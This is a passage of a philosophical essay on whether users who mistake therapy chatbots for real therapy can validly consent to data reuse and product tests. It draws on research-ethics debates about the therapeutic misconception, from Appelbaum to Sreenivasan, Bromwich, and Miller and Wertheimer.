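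They tested this online on people with no medical role, first on 100 and then on another 135 to confirm the result. Participants read about an imaginary early-stage trial for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses people. Only 2.5% of those who understood the question about the study's purpose as the researchers meant it showed the misconception. Of those who seemed to have the misconception, 91.4% had understood the question differently.

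This is a serious problem for any survey that relies on one question about purpose, but it doesn't show that the misconception is rare among patients. Kim and colleagues asked people to imagine a trial, and someone who isn't ill has less reason to want to believe a doctor is choosing the treatment for her. A misread question about purpose also doesn't explain the mistake made by the young woman Appelbaum's team interviewed, because she was wrong about how her medication would be chosen.

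After Kim's group published another similar study, Appelbaum's *How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception* (2016) objected to treating the misconception as measurement error and said that many studies had found rates near or above 50%. In *Understanding the ‘therapeutic misconception’ from the research participant’s perspective* (2016), Kim and his co-authors replied that researchers still had no agreed definition, and that participants often say things that both support and contradict the misconception.

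The 2006 schizophrenia study suggests that both sides have a point. Its researchers read 87 patients a description of an imaginary drug trial and gave them six true-or-false statements about it. Sixty-nine percent got at least one wrong. The patients did worse on the false statements, so some may just have tended to agree with whatever they heard. But the researchers also asked 21 of the patients to explain their answers. Those who had answered correctly understood the ideas, and those who had answered wrongly gave clearer signs of a real misconception.

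Who takes part also affects the results. In a footnote to *How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception*, Appelbaum reports early results in which 36 people from a list of would-be research volunteers showed less therapeutic misconception than 55 patients from clinics. Kwesi and colleagues, Ueda and YouGov all recruited from panels of people who sign up for studies or surveys. If such people are better informed about data and consent than most chatbot users, their results will understate how common the false beliefs are.

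### Figures of speech

People who understand their situation can still talk as if they don't. *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* (2013) describes an earlier study in which Kim and his co-researchers questioned people about a Parkinson's disease trial. Half the participants would get a gene transfer into the brain, and half would get sham surgery, in which the surgeon drills a hole in the skull but implants nothing. When asked about a participant's chance of getting the sham, 83% correctly said 50%. When asked about their own chances, 55% gave the right number and the rest made only general remarks.

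Even people who had just given the correct odds for themselves made remarks that sounded like misconceptions, such as "I'd be disappointed if I don't get the real thing." They also talked about luck, positive thinking and the people who were praying for them. Kim compares them to fans of a losing team who say it has a good chance on Saturday. The fans know the league table, and everyone understands that they are expressing loyalty rather than making a forecast.

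"It's my therapist" can work the same way. People say it about their dog, their hairdresser or a long run without meaning it literally. A man who says it about ChatGPT may mean only that he feels better after using it. He and Denise might both tell YouGov that they have used AI for therapy, but only Denise has a mistaken belief that matters to her consent, because she expects a phone call in a crisis.

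The word "expect" is ambiguous as well. One of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees said he would definitely expect chatbots to follow the same privacy laws as counsellors, because it "should all be, you know, under the same umbrella privacy". He may have been predicting what companies do or saying what they ought to do, and only the prediction can be a false belief about the law. The questionnaire that Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues developed in *Therapeutic Misconception in Research Subjects* (2012) has a similar weakness. One of its statements, reprinted in Psychiatric News, is that a researcher's most important task is to make sure the research will help those who take part. Someone might agree because she thinks researchers should behave that way.

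Questions about particular events would get around most of this. For example, a survey could ask:

- If you told the chatbot tonight that you were about to kill yourself, would a person contact you? Who would it be?
- Is the company allowed to train new models on what you have typed?
- If you got better and no longer needed the chatbot, would the company have to tell you?
- If it started agreeing with you more often, who would have decided that, and why?

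The man who was speaking loosely would answer the first question with something like "Of course not, it's an app." Denise would say that someone from the company would call. Researchers would then have to check each answer against the product, because Jane would be right to say that her therapist would call. They could test whether a mistake was a deal-breaker by telling the user the truth and asking whether she would have signed up anyway, although people are not always good at predicting what they would have done.

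It would help to ask each question twice, once about users in general and once about the person answering, since Appelbaum's young woman could explain random assignment and still think it didn't apply to her. The right answer to some of the questions should be "yes", so that people who tend to agree don't all look mistaken. Where there is time for a conversation, *An Approach to Evaluating the Therapeutic Misconception* provides an interview guide that could serve as a model. The researchers tried it out on people in another Parkinson's gene-transfer trial. Interviewers ask participants how they decided to take part and consider their statements together.

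Wendler (2012), in *Time to stop worrying about the therapeutic misconception*, would go further and have researchers stop measuring the misconception and instead work out what participants in each study need to understand. For chatbots, that is good advice about the overall figure, because a survey finding that, say, 20% of users believe they are in therapy would combine people who expect to be rescued with people who just like the exercises. It would still be worth counting how many users hold each belief. For instance, a company that wants to train a model on its users' conversations needs to know how many of them think it isn't allowed to, and it could ask them.

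## The argument that the belief voids consent

Suppose Denise's company did ask, and she answered that it had to put her interests first and had made the chatbot warmer because that suited her. A strict research ethicist would say that the company never had her valid consent, at least for some of what it did. The argument goes like this:

1. Consent is valid only if the person substantially understands what she is authorizing.
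2. She doesn't substantially understand it unless she knows what kind of activity it is.
3. Someone who takes an activity for care directed at her own good, when it is not, is wrong about what kind of activity it is.
4. So her consent to it is not valid.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks Denise's consent was good enough has to reject a premise or show that she isn't making this sort of mistake.

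### Consent as authorization

The demand for substantial understanding comes from the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* gives the fullest account of autonomous authorization. They hold that consent is valid only if the person gives it intentionally, with substantial understanding and free of anyone else's control. Beauchamp's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* (2017) calls autonomous authorization the "basic meaning" of informed consent. It lists disclosure and understanding as separate elements, so a doctor who explains everything clearly still doesn't have informed consent until the patient understands the explanation.

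Consent requires this much out of respect for autonomy, a person's control over her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Beauchamp and James Childress, who compare an autonomous person to an independent government that sets its own policies. If a government signs a military alliance believing it is a trade deal, it has signed a treaty but has not decided to go to war for another country.

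Substantial understanding is less than complete understanding. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, reject Faden and Beauchamp's view, but they grant that no sensible version of it requires a participant to know the exact probability of every possible harm. A rough idea of the most common and most serious harms might be enough. They also report that Faden and Beauchamp decide what a person must understand by asking what she would consider relevant to her decision. A fact can be relevant to a decision without being enough to reverse it, so the company can't defend itself by showing that Denise would have signed up anyway.

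O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, notes that Faden and Beauchamp make an exception for "open withholding", in which a person agrees to go without certain facts. A participant in a blind trial can therefore give valid consent without knowing which pill she will get, provided she knows that nobody will tell her. A chatbot company could get the same kind of consent by telling subscribers that it sometimes tests different versions and won't say when.

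Denise understands the exercises well enough, since she correctly expects a program to question her gloomy thoughts. She understands the terms of service much less well because she never read them. People can knowingly agree to things they haven't looked into, as when someone tells a mechanic to do whatever the car needs. But Denise assumed that the terms contained nothing surprising, which is different from agreeing to whatever was in them.

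But autonomy can't be the only reason consent matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts. His refusal is uninformed, so it isn't autonomous, yet medical practice still forbids his doctors to strap him down and operate. This doesn't refute the first premise, because a person may need to understand the facts to give up a right but not to keep it. For example, if Denise cancelled her subscription because of a false rumour, the company would still have to stop billing her.

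### Why a harmless mistake might still matter

As far as Denise can tell, nothing bad has happened to her, so it's natural to wonder why her beliefs about the company should matter. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe raised much the same doubt about medical research in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Misconception* (2006). They took Appelbaum and his colleagues to be worried mainly that people in trials end up worse off than patients in ordinary care, which often isn't true.

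Appelbaum and Lidz replied that this had never been their concern. They said that people with the misconception cannot give adequate informed consent, and that this harms their dignity and their ability to make meaningful decisions, whatever happens to their health. They added that Miller and Joffe had ended up largely adopting the view they had wrongly attributed to their opponents, that the prospect of worse outcomes is, with some exceptions, the only reason to correct the misconception.

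A notorious study supports Appelbaum and Lidz on the main point. As O'Neil recounts, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital injected patients with live cancer cells for a purely scientific purpose, without telling them what the injection contained or that it wasn't for their benefit. The researchers argued that the patients didn't need to know this to protect themselves, because the injection posed no serious risk. Even if they were right about the risk, they had taken from the patients a decision about what went into their own bodies, which is objectionable whatever the outcome.

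But the case doesn't show that a mistake is enough to void consent, because the researchers also withheld information from the patients. To isolate the effect of the mistake, we have to imagine that they explained the injection clearly and that one patient listened and nodded but still thought it was treatment. It is much less obvious that the researchers wronged him. Some people will say that he still never agreed to be experimented on, and others that he had his chance to find out. The cancer cell example can't settle that disagreement.

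Denise didn't know about the test of the warmer chatbot, and perhaps it did her no harm. By Appelbaum and Lidz's reasoning, the company still used her in an experiment she hadn't decided to join. That seems right, although changing a chatbot's tone is a much smaller intrusion than injecting someone with cancer cells. An objection to the test also has to rest on a right not to be influenced in ways one hasn't agreed to, which is harder to define than a right over one's body.

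### Why the aim might matter more than other facts

Even if consent requires understanding, people can be wrong about many details of what they agree to and still consent. Defenders of the argument therefore need to explain why a mistake about the kind of activity matters more. Churchill and colleagues offer a reason in *Why We Should Continue to Worry about the Therapeutic Misconception* (2013), a reply to Wendler's call to stop worrying about the misconception. They call his arguments "fragmentary, often illogical", and claim that a clear explanation of the chief aim of research gives the other elements of consent their meaning.

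Suppose a consent form mentions a blood test on day 14. A patient who thinks she is receiving care will assume that her doctor is checking how she is doing and might change her treatment based on the result. In a trial, the test may be only for collecting data, so she can read the sentence correctly and still not know what she has agreed to.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot's terms of service. Suppose Denise did read hers, and they said, "We may adjust how the chatbot responds to you." If she believes the company must put her first, she will read this as a promise to adapt to her progress. If the terms said, "We use conversations to improve our service," she might think of better exercises for herself next month. Both sentences could be true, and she could repeat them word for word and still not suspect that the company may be testing what keeps her subscribed.

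People who know what kind of activity they are taking part in also know which protections to expect. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) points out that some routine features of trials, such as fixed doses, might be unethical in ordinary medicine because they may expose patients to unnecessary harm. Likewise, a therapist who secretly flattered a random half of her clients to see whether they cancelled fewer sessions would risk serious professional discipline. Someone who thinks she is in therapy may be less watchful because she assumes nobody would do this to her.

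Still, the aim doesn't change the meaning of everything. A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the spine with a needle, causes a headache in up to a third of people, according to Millum and Bromwich. The headache hurts as much in a trial as in a diagnosis, though the person gets something different in return. Similarly, knowing the aim of an exercise on guilt would add little to what Denise will learn by doing it.

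Churchill and colleagues' claim also doesn't show that consent fails. They give a good reason for researchers to explain the aim of a study. But someone could accept that, and even think that researchers who don't explain it act badly, while denying that missing the explanation invalidates a participant's consent. Millum and Bromwich take roughly this position, since they hold that researchers must often disclose things that participants need not understand. So Churchill and colleagues' point supports the second premise only for those who already accept the first.

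### Is a missing duty a difference in kind?

Denise knows that she is typing to a program. If a mistake about the "kind of activity" has to be a gross error, such as believing that a human therapist is writing the replies, then the argument doesn't apply to her. It would apply to a user who believed that a companion character labelled "therapist" was a licensed clinician, but to few others.

But defenders of the argument can't read it that narrowly. The young woman who hoped her treatment wasn't assigned by chance knew she was in a study and was wrong only about how her treatment would be chosen. If that isn't a mistake about the kind of activity, the argument doesn't apply to the patients who inspired it.

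The definition that Henderson and colleagues agreed on in 2007 distinguishes research from care by its purpose. Miller, Joffe, Lidz and Churchill all signed that paper, so people on both sides of the dispute accept this distinction. Chatbot companies and therapists are easier to tell apart by their duties than by their purposes, since both want to make money and may both want to help.

So a missing duty can be a difference in kind, but it can't always be one, or much of everyday commerce would rest on invalid consent. Suppose a man wrongly believes that his bank must put his interests first. He opens a savings account at 3% and gets 3%. Despite his mistake about the bank, he knew what he was agreeing to. Then the bank recommends an investment fund, and he buys it without comparing it with others because he thinks the bank had to pick the best one for him. He has mistaken a sales pitch for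 impartial advice. The bank lacks the same duty in both cases, but this changes what he is dealing with only in the second.

Denise's exercises are like the savings account. She asked for a method of questioning her thoughts, and she still got one even though the company doesn't have a therapist's duties. The test of the warmer version is like the investment fund, because she thinks the change was a decision about her progress when it was assigned at random. Training new models on her conversations is also a different activity from the one she thinks she joined, because she believes she is only confiding in something that helps her when she is also supplying training data for a product. Her expectation of a phone call in a crisis is probably better described as a mistake about what the service includes. If the call was important enough to her, that mistake could still invalidate her consent,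 but we wouldn't need to say that she had misunderstood the kind of activity.

How much these differences matter also depends on what alternatives the user had. O'Neil says that a trial's departures from ordinary care will often be material to a participant's decision, at least when she could have had the treatment in ordinary practice instead. If Denise chose the chatbot over a psychologist, it matters a great deal that the chatbot doesn't come with a psychologist's duties. For the student in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews who couldn't afford a counsellor, the same fact may have mattered little to her decision to use a chatbot, but it could still affect what she chose to tell it.

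### Would too much consent be void?

Many people resist the argument because it also seems to invalidate much of the consent given in medical research. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey, led by Steven Joffe, of people in US cancer trials. In it, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% weren't sure. Some 64% did not identify that being in a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires substantial understanding and these people lacked it, their doctors experimented on them without valid consent. O'Neil says this would mean that researchers have for years engaged in "the wholesale violation of their subjects' rights". He suggests that this may be implausible enough by itself to justify rejecting the theory.

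The argument from the therapeutic misconception doesn't void consent to ordinary treatment just because many patients have only a vague idea of what their surgeon is going to do. They are still right about what kind of activity it is. A woman who has her appendix removed thinks the operation is for her own good, and it is. Her consent would be in doubt only if she failed to understand other things that the first premise requires, such as the main risks.

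Lynn Jansen, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, argues in *Two Models of Informed Consent* (2022) that care and research need different models of consent, with a less demanding standard for care. She concludes that people who think the requirements have become inflated and people who think nobody takes them seriously enough are both partly right. In ordinary care, the patient must have access to the relevant information, whether or not she takes it in, but research requires more. Jansen has us imagine a willing participant who has had every opportunity to learn about a trial and doesn't want to know. If a researcher who is aware of this still shouldn't enrol her, as seems plausible, then consent to research requires more than a fair opportunity to be informed.

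Jansen's standard for research is in one way even stricter than Faden and Beauchamp's. She thinks biases such as unrealistic optimism can compromise consent, and she would require appreciation as well as understanding. (She once treated such biases as a threat to voluntariness, until Appelbaum persuaded her that people in medical ethics use that word for outside pressure.) A participant who can explain randomization but doesn't believe it applies to her would not meet this standard. Neither would Denise if someone explained the company's test to her and she still thought her version was chosen for her good.

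The boldest reply about research is that common practice is wrong. Medicine has a poor record on consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes ancient Greek advice to doctors to "conceal most things from the patient", and doctors' judgment prevailed over patients' consent until well into the 20th century. Researchers at a respectable hospital saw nothing wrong with injecting cancer cells into patients without their knowledge. Anyone who defended them by appealing to accepted practice would have been wrong.

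Even people who have thought hard about consent don't act as if they believe the argument. Millum and Bromwich point out that, if they did, we should expect an outcry and a halt to trials until researchers could test for understanding. Neither has happened. They also describe a 2019 study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, in which a panel of experts agreed on the facts people must understand before they give samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants still didn't understand all the facts after going over them again and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had got them wrong.

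This is better evidence than the fact that trials continue, because the experts had set the standard themselves and had no obvious excuse for not applying it. But biobank research carries little risk, and they might have been stricter about an experimental brain implant. Their hesitation suggests that what a person must understand depends on what is at stake for her. That fits badly with Appelbaum and Lidz's claim that the misconception matters even when nobody ends up worse off.

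Defenders can also make the conclusion less alarming without giving it up. Millum and Bromwich say that a doctor who has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding may be ethically permitted to go ahead, even though she is innocently mistaken in thinking she has valid consent. Much of the "wholesale violation" might be innocent in this way, though this excuse gets weaker every year because researchers who have read the surveys have reason to suspect that their participants are confused. The violation may also be smaller than the surveys suggest if Kim is right that many apparent misconceptions come from misread questions.

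The consent process could also improve. In 2006, Appelbaum and Lidz said it was premature to tolerate the misconception widely when nobody had studied what it would take to dispel it or how that would affect recruitment. By 2021, Appelbaum was more optimistic. Psychiatric News quotes him as saying that a simple intervention "may make a big difference" to the quality of consent, and that researchers' fears of losing recruits appeared unwarranted. However, the 2017 trial of such an intervention used hypothetical studies, and he described applying the methods to actual research as the next step.

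Better explanations won't make everyone understand. O'Neil argues that no measure can guarantee understanding, and that at some point responsibility for the mistake must pass from the researcher to the participant, which autonomous authorization doesn't allow. This seems to me the more serious problem, since it would remain even if only one participant in a thousand were confused. A defender can answer that a researcher who spots the confusion should explain again or recruit somebody else. But the researcher can't spot it if the participant answers every question correctly and never mentions the false belief.

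The objection that too much consent would be void gives chatbot companies little support. It relies on our confidence that most medical research is permissible, and few people are as confident that a company may train its next product on a stranger's account of her affair because she once clicked "Agree". Accepting that such consent is void would also do much less harm in the chatbot case. Halting cancer trials until every participant understood them could delay treatments that save lives. If Denise's company had to leave her out of its test until she understood it, she could continue her exercises, and the company would know slightly less about why people cancel.

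## The argument that consent can survive the belief when the user benefits

Denise sleeps better than she did before she subscribed, and she sees her friends again. If she had asked her doctor about the exercises beforehand, he would probably have told her to go ahead. Some philosophers think a person like Denise can validly consent to something she has misunderstood, provided it is good for her.

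### When someone else has checked the risks

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan first made this argument in *The Lancet* in 2003. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) finds three mistakes in the usual view of consent. It treats an aspiration, that participants should understand what researchers tell them, as a minimum standard. It makes researchers wholly responsible for whether participants understand. Worst of all, it would force researchers to stop many otherwise ethical studies, because the therapeutic misconception is so common. Replying to Sreenivasan in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, Bromwich (2014) quotes his remark that the justification for a rule with such consequences "had better be pretty impressive".

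One plausible justification is that understanding lets people protect their own interests. For example, a patient who knows that a drug might damage her liver can refuse it. But if that is the whole justification, the rule has no point when her interests are already safe. The argument goes like this:

1. Consent requires understanding so that people can protect their interests.
2. If independent reviewers have correctly found that a trial is worth its risks to the participant, counting only the benefits to her, then joining it is in her interests whether or not she understands it.
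3. So if she misunderstands such a trial, her interests are still protected.
4. So her consent to it can be valid.

Sreenivasan calls the condition in the second premise a favourable risk-direct benefit ratio. The word "direct" excludes benefits to future patients, so researchers can't justify a dangerous trial by pointing to the lives it might save. He also requires the trial to have ethics committee approval, comply with the regulations and be past phase I. The participant must be a competent adult who agrees voluntarily after receiving the relevant information, but doesn't have to have understood it.

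Suppose a woman with high blood pressure joins a trial of two effective drugs. The researchers tell her that a computer will choose between them at random, but she goes home thinking her doctor picked hers. If the committee was right that either drug would do her much more good than harm, Sreenivasan would call her consent "perfectly valid".

The first premise is doubtful, because consent also protects people's control over their own lives. That is why the cancer cell injections at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital were wrong even if they were safe. The woman with high blood pressure had far more control than those patients, but only because the researchers told her more and she understood more, and neither depends on how well the drugs work.

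The second premise is narrow because, as Bromwich reconstructs the argument, the committee's finding protects only the participant's clinical interests. People also care about their privacy, money and religion, and a trial that improves someone's blood pressure can still go against any of these.

### Bromwich's replies

Bromwich argues that no trial fits Sreenivasan's argument, because those with a favourable ratio are rare and nobody in them has the therapeutic misconception.

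Bromwich starts with a trial that ought to be an easy case for him, a comparison of two treatments that doctors already prescribe. Doctors sincerely disagree about which is better (clinical equipoise). A patient could get either treatment in ordinary care, depending on her doctor, so joining the trial seems to leave her no worse off. But researchers usually need more data than a doctor would collect, so they add blood draws, scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures, which carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. The trial is therefore slightly riskier than ordinary care and offers her the same benefit. By this reasoning, Bromwich excludes all phase I research and most later trials.

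Whether she is right depends on what we compare the trial with. If a drug halves a patient's risk of a stroke and the researchers take one extra blood sample, joining the trial is much better for the patient than going untreated, and only slightly worse than getting the same drug from a family doctor. Sreenivasan's definition, as Bromwich quotes it, doesn't mention ordinary care. If the comparison is with no treatment, many more trials meet the definition, but the second premise is less plausible, because a trial that is better than no treatment may not be in the interests of someone who could have had the drug without the extra blood sample.

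Sreenivasan's defenders might extend the argument to all low-risk research, including studies that use needles. Bromwich replies that extending it this way would remove the reason for accepting it. Misinformed consent was supposed to be harmless because the participant's interests were already protected, and they are no longer protected once the research is riskier than ordinary care.

Bromwich's second reply concerns the few studies that add no procedures, such as a hospital's comparison of two routines using only the results its staff record anyway. She agrees that these studies have a favourable ratio, but says their patients rightly believe they are receiving care directed at their well-being, so they have no misconception for Sreenivasan to excuse.

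This doesn't follow under Henderson and colleagues' definition, because a person can benefit from a study and still have the misconception if they don't understand its purpose. Suppose a hospital gives a random half of its patients their blood pressure pill in the evening instead of the morning, to find out which works better for patients generally. One patient thinks her doctor chose evenings because she sleeps badly. She is right that the pill is for her own good, but she doesn't know that the hospital is running a study to produce knowledge for others. She also has the misconception as Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz first defined it, because the hospital assigned her to evenings at random.

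Bromwich's reply works for a hospital that only wants to improve its own wards, because such a project doesn't aim to produce generalizable knowledge. It also works against people who count any high hope of benefit as a misconception. A speaker quoted in the MRCT Center's *June 2025 Bioethics Collaborative Summary* (2025) pointed out that such hopes may be accurate when a trial compares two treatments that both help, but could be a misconception in an early trial of an untested therapy.

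So Sreenivasan can still use his examples. But the evening-pill patient's benefit doesn't show that her consent is valid, since researchers can wrong people who benefit.

Sreenivasan suggests that if a reliable reviewer has found a trial's risk-benefit ratio favourable, we should treat an ignorant decision to join it like an ignorant decision to stay out, which everyone accepts as valid. Bromwich's third reply, which doesn't depend on how many trials meet that condition, is that consent gives up a right, while refusal keeps it, as the patient who turned down a safe operation did. If a woman agrees to a biopsy because she thinks it is a vaccination, the doctor who takes a piece of her liver does something she never permitted.

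This is right, but it shows only that a person must understand something about what she permits. Bromwich concedes that the amount may be small. She points out that she could sell you her laptop without knowing what you plan to do with it, and that people can join a trial of a new tuberculosis drug before anyone knows all its risks. The woman who expected a vaccination was wrong about what the doctor would do to her body, whereas the evening-pill patient knows which drug she is swallowing and what it is for. If consent requires only that much understanding, the evening-pill patient has consented.

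### Who reviews a chatbot?

An ethics committee reads the plan for a trial before anyone joins. Denise's company has no such committee, so its employees decide whether the product is good enough and what to do with her words. Jane's therapist did part of a reviewer's job when she judged that a chatbot would suit Jane. But she may have wanted to take on more patients, and she assessed whether the chatbot would help Jane, not what its maker would do with the transcripts.

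Published trials suggest that some chatbots relieve mild depression, at least for a while. But the trials measure symptoms, so they can't show whether that relief is worth it for Denise if a company reuses her account of her divorce in its next product.

A good reason for the reviewer to be independent is that employees who sincerely think of their chatbot as therapy might overlook the difference between a change that helps users and one that keeps them subscribed. People at the MRCT Center's meeting acknowledged a similar problem in research: researchers often have the therapeutic misconception themselves, which makes it almost impossible for participants to understand.

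A company could hire outside reviewers, but it would have to consult them repeatedly. A trial's protocol fixes what the researchers will do, whereas a chatbot can change overnight. ChatGPT did in April 2025, so approval given that March would have been for a noticeably different product. Reviewers would also need to know who would use the chatbot. Researchers can exclude people for whom a trial would be dangerous, but almost anyone can download an app.

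If good reviewers approved Denise's exercises for people with mild depression, Sreenivasan's argument would support her consent to them. The argument would add little, though, because she already understands the exercises well enough. She needs it for what she doesn't understand, such as the reuse of her conversations.

### Is her data like an extra blood test?

Reusing Denise's conversations resembles the extra procedures in a trial because the company does it to learn something, it carries a risk to her, and she doesn't need it for her exercises. If she wrote about an affair in an exercise on guilt and someone later traced the reused transcript to her, she would be harmed by something the exercise did not require.

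An extra blood draw involves a new needle, however, while the company reuses words the user typed for her own benefit. A closer comparison is leftover blood, which a patient agreed to have drawn for a diagnosis and the laboratory then keeps for research. O'Neil reports that many people think this storage requires consent, although it involves no further contact with the patient's body, and that some think each new study requires consent again. But researchers routinely study medical records without consent, which he calls fairly uncontroversial as long as they protect confidentiality. A company that only promises to remove names from its transcripts, and can later change its terms, hasn't clearly met that condition.

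A chatbot can also involve extra procedures in the stricter sense. If it asked Denise twenty questions about her marriage because the company wanted material for a new product on relationships, and the questions had no bearing on her exercises, they would be much more like an unnecessary blood draw.

The company might say that the package as a whole is still good for her, because she has recovered from a depression and the chance of a leak is small. But reviewers should also assess each part separately. Bromwich and Rid, in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?* (2014), describe the standard procedure for research, in which reviewers weigh the risks and benefits of each intervention before they judge the study as a whole. Otherwise, researchers could add a pointless biopsy to the trial of any sufficiently good drug. The benefits of the exercises outweigh their risks for Denise,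 but the reuse fails this test because it carries some risk and gives her no benefit.

Denise may pay less because the company trains models on her conversations. If it would have to charge $25 a month without that data, she saves $10 a month. Many people would accept that trade, but Denise can't weigh it while she believes the law keeps her words confidential.

### The two depression trials

Sreenivasan's argument relies on a reviewer having protected the participant. Franklin Miller, who had debated the misconception with Appelbaum and Lidz, and the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a broader view. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), they treat consent as a transaction between two people, both of whom can be treated unfairly. They object that autonomous authorization neglects risk and benefit when it sets the conditions for valid consent, and keeps people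 out of studies that they would probably want to join and that would help them or at least do them no harm. They also consider it unfair to researchers, who aren't told clearly when they can rely on a person's consent and have no reasonable limit on their duty to make people understand.

Elisa Hurley retells Miller and Wertheimer's main example in a tribute to Wertheimer for PRIM&R, a research ethics organization. A trial randomly assigns people to one of two standard treatments for depression, which researchers expect to have similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain this clearly, but some participants still believe that the doctor will choose the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer say that these participants' consent is valid. The participants had adequate information and chose to take part in something likely to help them, so turning them away would be disrespectful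 and unfair.

In the other trial, which compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo, Miller and Wertheimer say the same misconception does void consent. The new drug's risks and benefits are much less certain, and some participants will get no active treatment for their depression. Someone who thinks a doctor is choosing for her will not appreciate this "known potential for disadvantage".

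The participants in both trials believe that the doctor will pick what is best for them. In the first trial, the belief conceals a random choice between two treatments they might have got anyway. In the second, it conceals the chance of going without treatment. The young woman who hoped her medication wasn't chosen by chance was in a trial with a placebo group, so Miller and Wertheimer could agree with Appelbaum about her and still think he generalizes too far.

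Their first verdict is plausible for most people, but it is less clear for someone who would never let chance choose her medicine, even between two treatments with similar risks. Perhaps a doctor once gave her the wrong drug, and she has insisted on careful individual choices ever since. Miller and Wertheimer hold that consent is valid when researchers treat people fairly in making decisions "consistent with their preferences and values", but her decision isn't consistent with her own preferences and values.

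They could reply that the researchers treated her fairly, because they explained the assignment and couldn't have known how much she minded it. Similarly, if a man misreads a clearly printed size label in a shop and buys a coat that doesn't fit, the sale is still valid, since shopkeepers couldn't do business if every private mistake cancelled a sale. But a shopkeeper who hears him say "I'm so glad it's a large" while he is holding a small should tell him. In the same way, a researcher who hears a participant thank the doctor for choosing her pill should explain the assignment again, which would be easier than excluding her.

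Some defenders of a stricter view would permit the first trial for a different reason. O'Neil notes that Ruth Faden, who helped devise autonomous authorization, and several colleagues argued in 2014 that when a trial compares approved, widely used treatments, patients need to consent only to the treatment, not separately to the research. This holds only if people have no separate right not to be experimented on, because a patient wouldn't give up such a right just by knowingly taking the pill.

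Hurley isn't persuaded by Miller and Wertheimer. She accepts that the consent process can differ between high-risk and low-risk studies, but she objects to the idea that, if the risks are low enough, researchers needn't worry much about whether people know they are research subjects. She thinks respect for participants means always caring whether they understand that the study aims at general knowledge and follows a protocol.

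Miller and Wertheimer still require good-faith efforts to explain the research, and they expect researchers in general to be reasonably confident that participants understand. They could condemn the cancer cell injections as firmly as Hurley would, because those researchers made no such effort. But they say that trials resembling ordinary practice call for only minimal concern about correcting the misconception. Hurley is right to object to this. If a researcher can clear up a participant's confusion in two minutes, the study's low risk is a poor reason not to do so. But it doesn't follow that the participant's consent is invalid if the confusion remains, and Hurley's post doesn't establish that it is.

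### Which trial is a chatbot like?

A chatbot company might compare two wordings of the exercise on overgeneralization, both taken from standard CBT manuals. If Denise thinks her version was chosen for her, but it was assigned at random, she is in much the same position as a participant in the first depression trial. Either wording would probably help her, and it is hard to believe she would have refused either.

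The warmer chatbot is different. A program that agrees with a depressed person more often might comfort her, or it might stop questioning the gloomy thoughts she is paying it to question. The company doesn't know which, and it measures cancellations rather than recovery. The comparison with the second trial is inexact because nobody gets a placebo. But as in that trial, Denise may end up with something worse than she would otherwise have had, and her belief that the company is looking after her keeps her from noticing.

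We can ask the same question about using a chatbot at all, and the answer depends on what else the person would have done. The student who couldn't afford a counsellor gave up no treatment by talking to ChatGPT. But a man with severe depression might reach the top of a psychologist's waiting list and turn down the appointment because he believes he is already in therapy. He would be like a trial participant who gets the placebo without appreciating that this could happen. The chatbot may be the same in both cases, and a company that sells to anyone with a credit card won't know which kind of user it has.

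Even the harmless test of wording falls short of the first depression trial in how clearly people were informed. Miller and Wertheimer's researchers had clearly told people about the random assignment, whereas Denise's company mentioned its tests in its terms, which it had little reason to think she would read. A commenter on Hurley's post complained that researchers expect people to understand consent forms of 18, 24 or even 32 pages that are harder to read than *The Economist*. By Miller and Wertheimer's standard, a company that informs people this way can't blame them for the misunderstanding.

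### Checking harder when more is at stake

Bromwich and Rid think that autonomous authorization can take account of risk without lowering the standard for valid consent, by varying how thoroughly researchers must check that participants have met it. In a study with three blood draws and no treatment, the researcher should explain the purpose and the risks in plain language. If a competent adult then agrees, the researcher can presume that he understood. For a lumbar puncture done only for research, she might ask the participant informally why he is willing to have it. For an early trial of a new brain cancer treatment that includes such a puncture, someone independent of the study might test his understanding with validated questions.

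The reason is partly statistical. People who understand a risk are less willing to take it, so the riskier the study, the more likely it is that someone who agrees has misunderstood. Suppose researchers approach 100 people, and 30 of them misunderstand the risks and would agree to any study. If the study is a simple blood draw, perhaps 60 of the other 70 also agree, so a third of the volunteers have misunderstood. If it is a lumbar puncture with no benefit to them, perhaps only 10 of the 70 agree, so three-quarters of the volunteers have misunderstood.

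The figures in this example are invented, but real research participants have shown the same confusion. Bromwich and Rid cite interviews with 263 participants in clinical research. Of these, 63 said the research carried no risk, and another 37 named only the risks of the standard treatment that came with it.

If a person joins a low-risk study that he has badly misunderstood, and gives no sign of this, Miller and Wertheimer can say that he gave valid consent. Bromwich and Rid hold that he didn't, but that the researcher made an innocent mistake. Their description seems more accurate, because it doesn't imply that he agreed to something he never understood.

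Bromwich and Rid also say that researchers should check participants' understanding more carefully when a study's purpose is controversial, even if the physical risk is low. One of their examples is a study of products made from pigs in a mainly Muslim population. A Muslim who agrees to take part may well not have understood that the products come from pigs, so the researcher should ask. The same goes for complicated features of a study, such as random assignment, when there is reason to suspect that people would refuse if they understood them.

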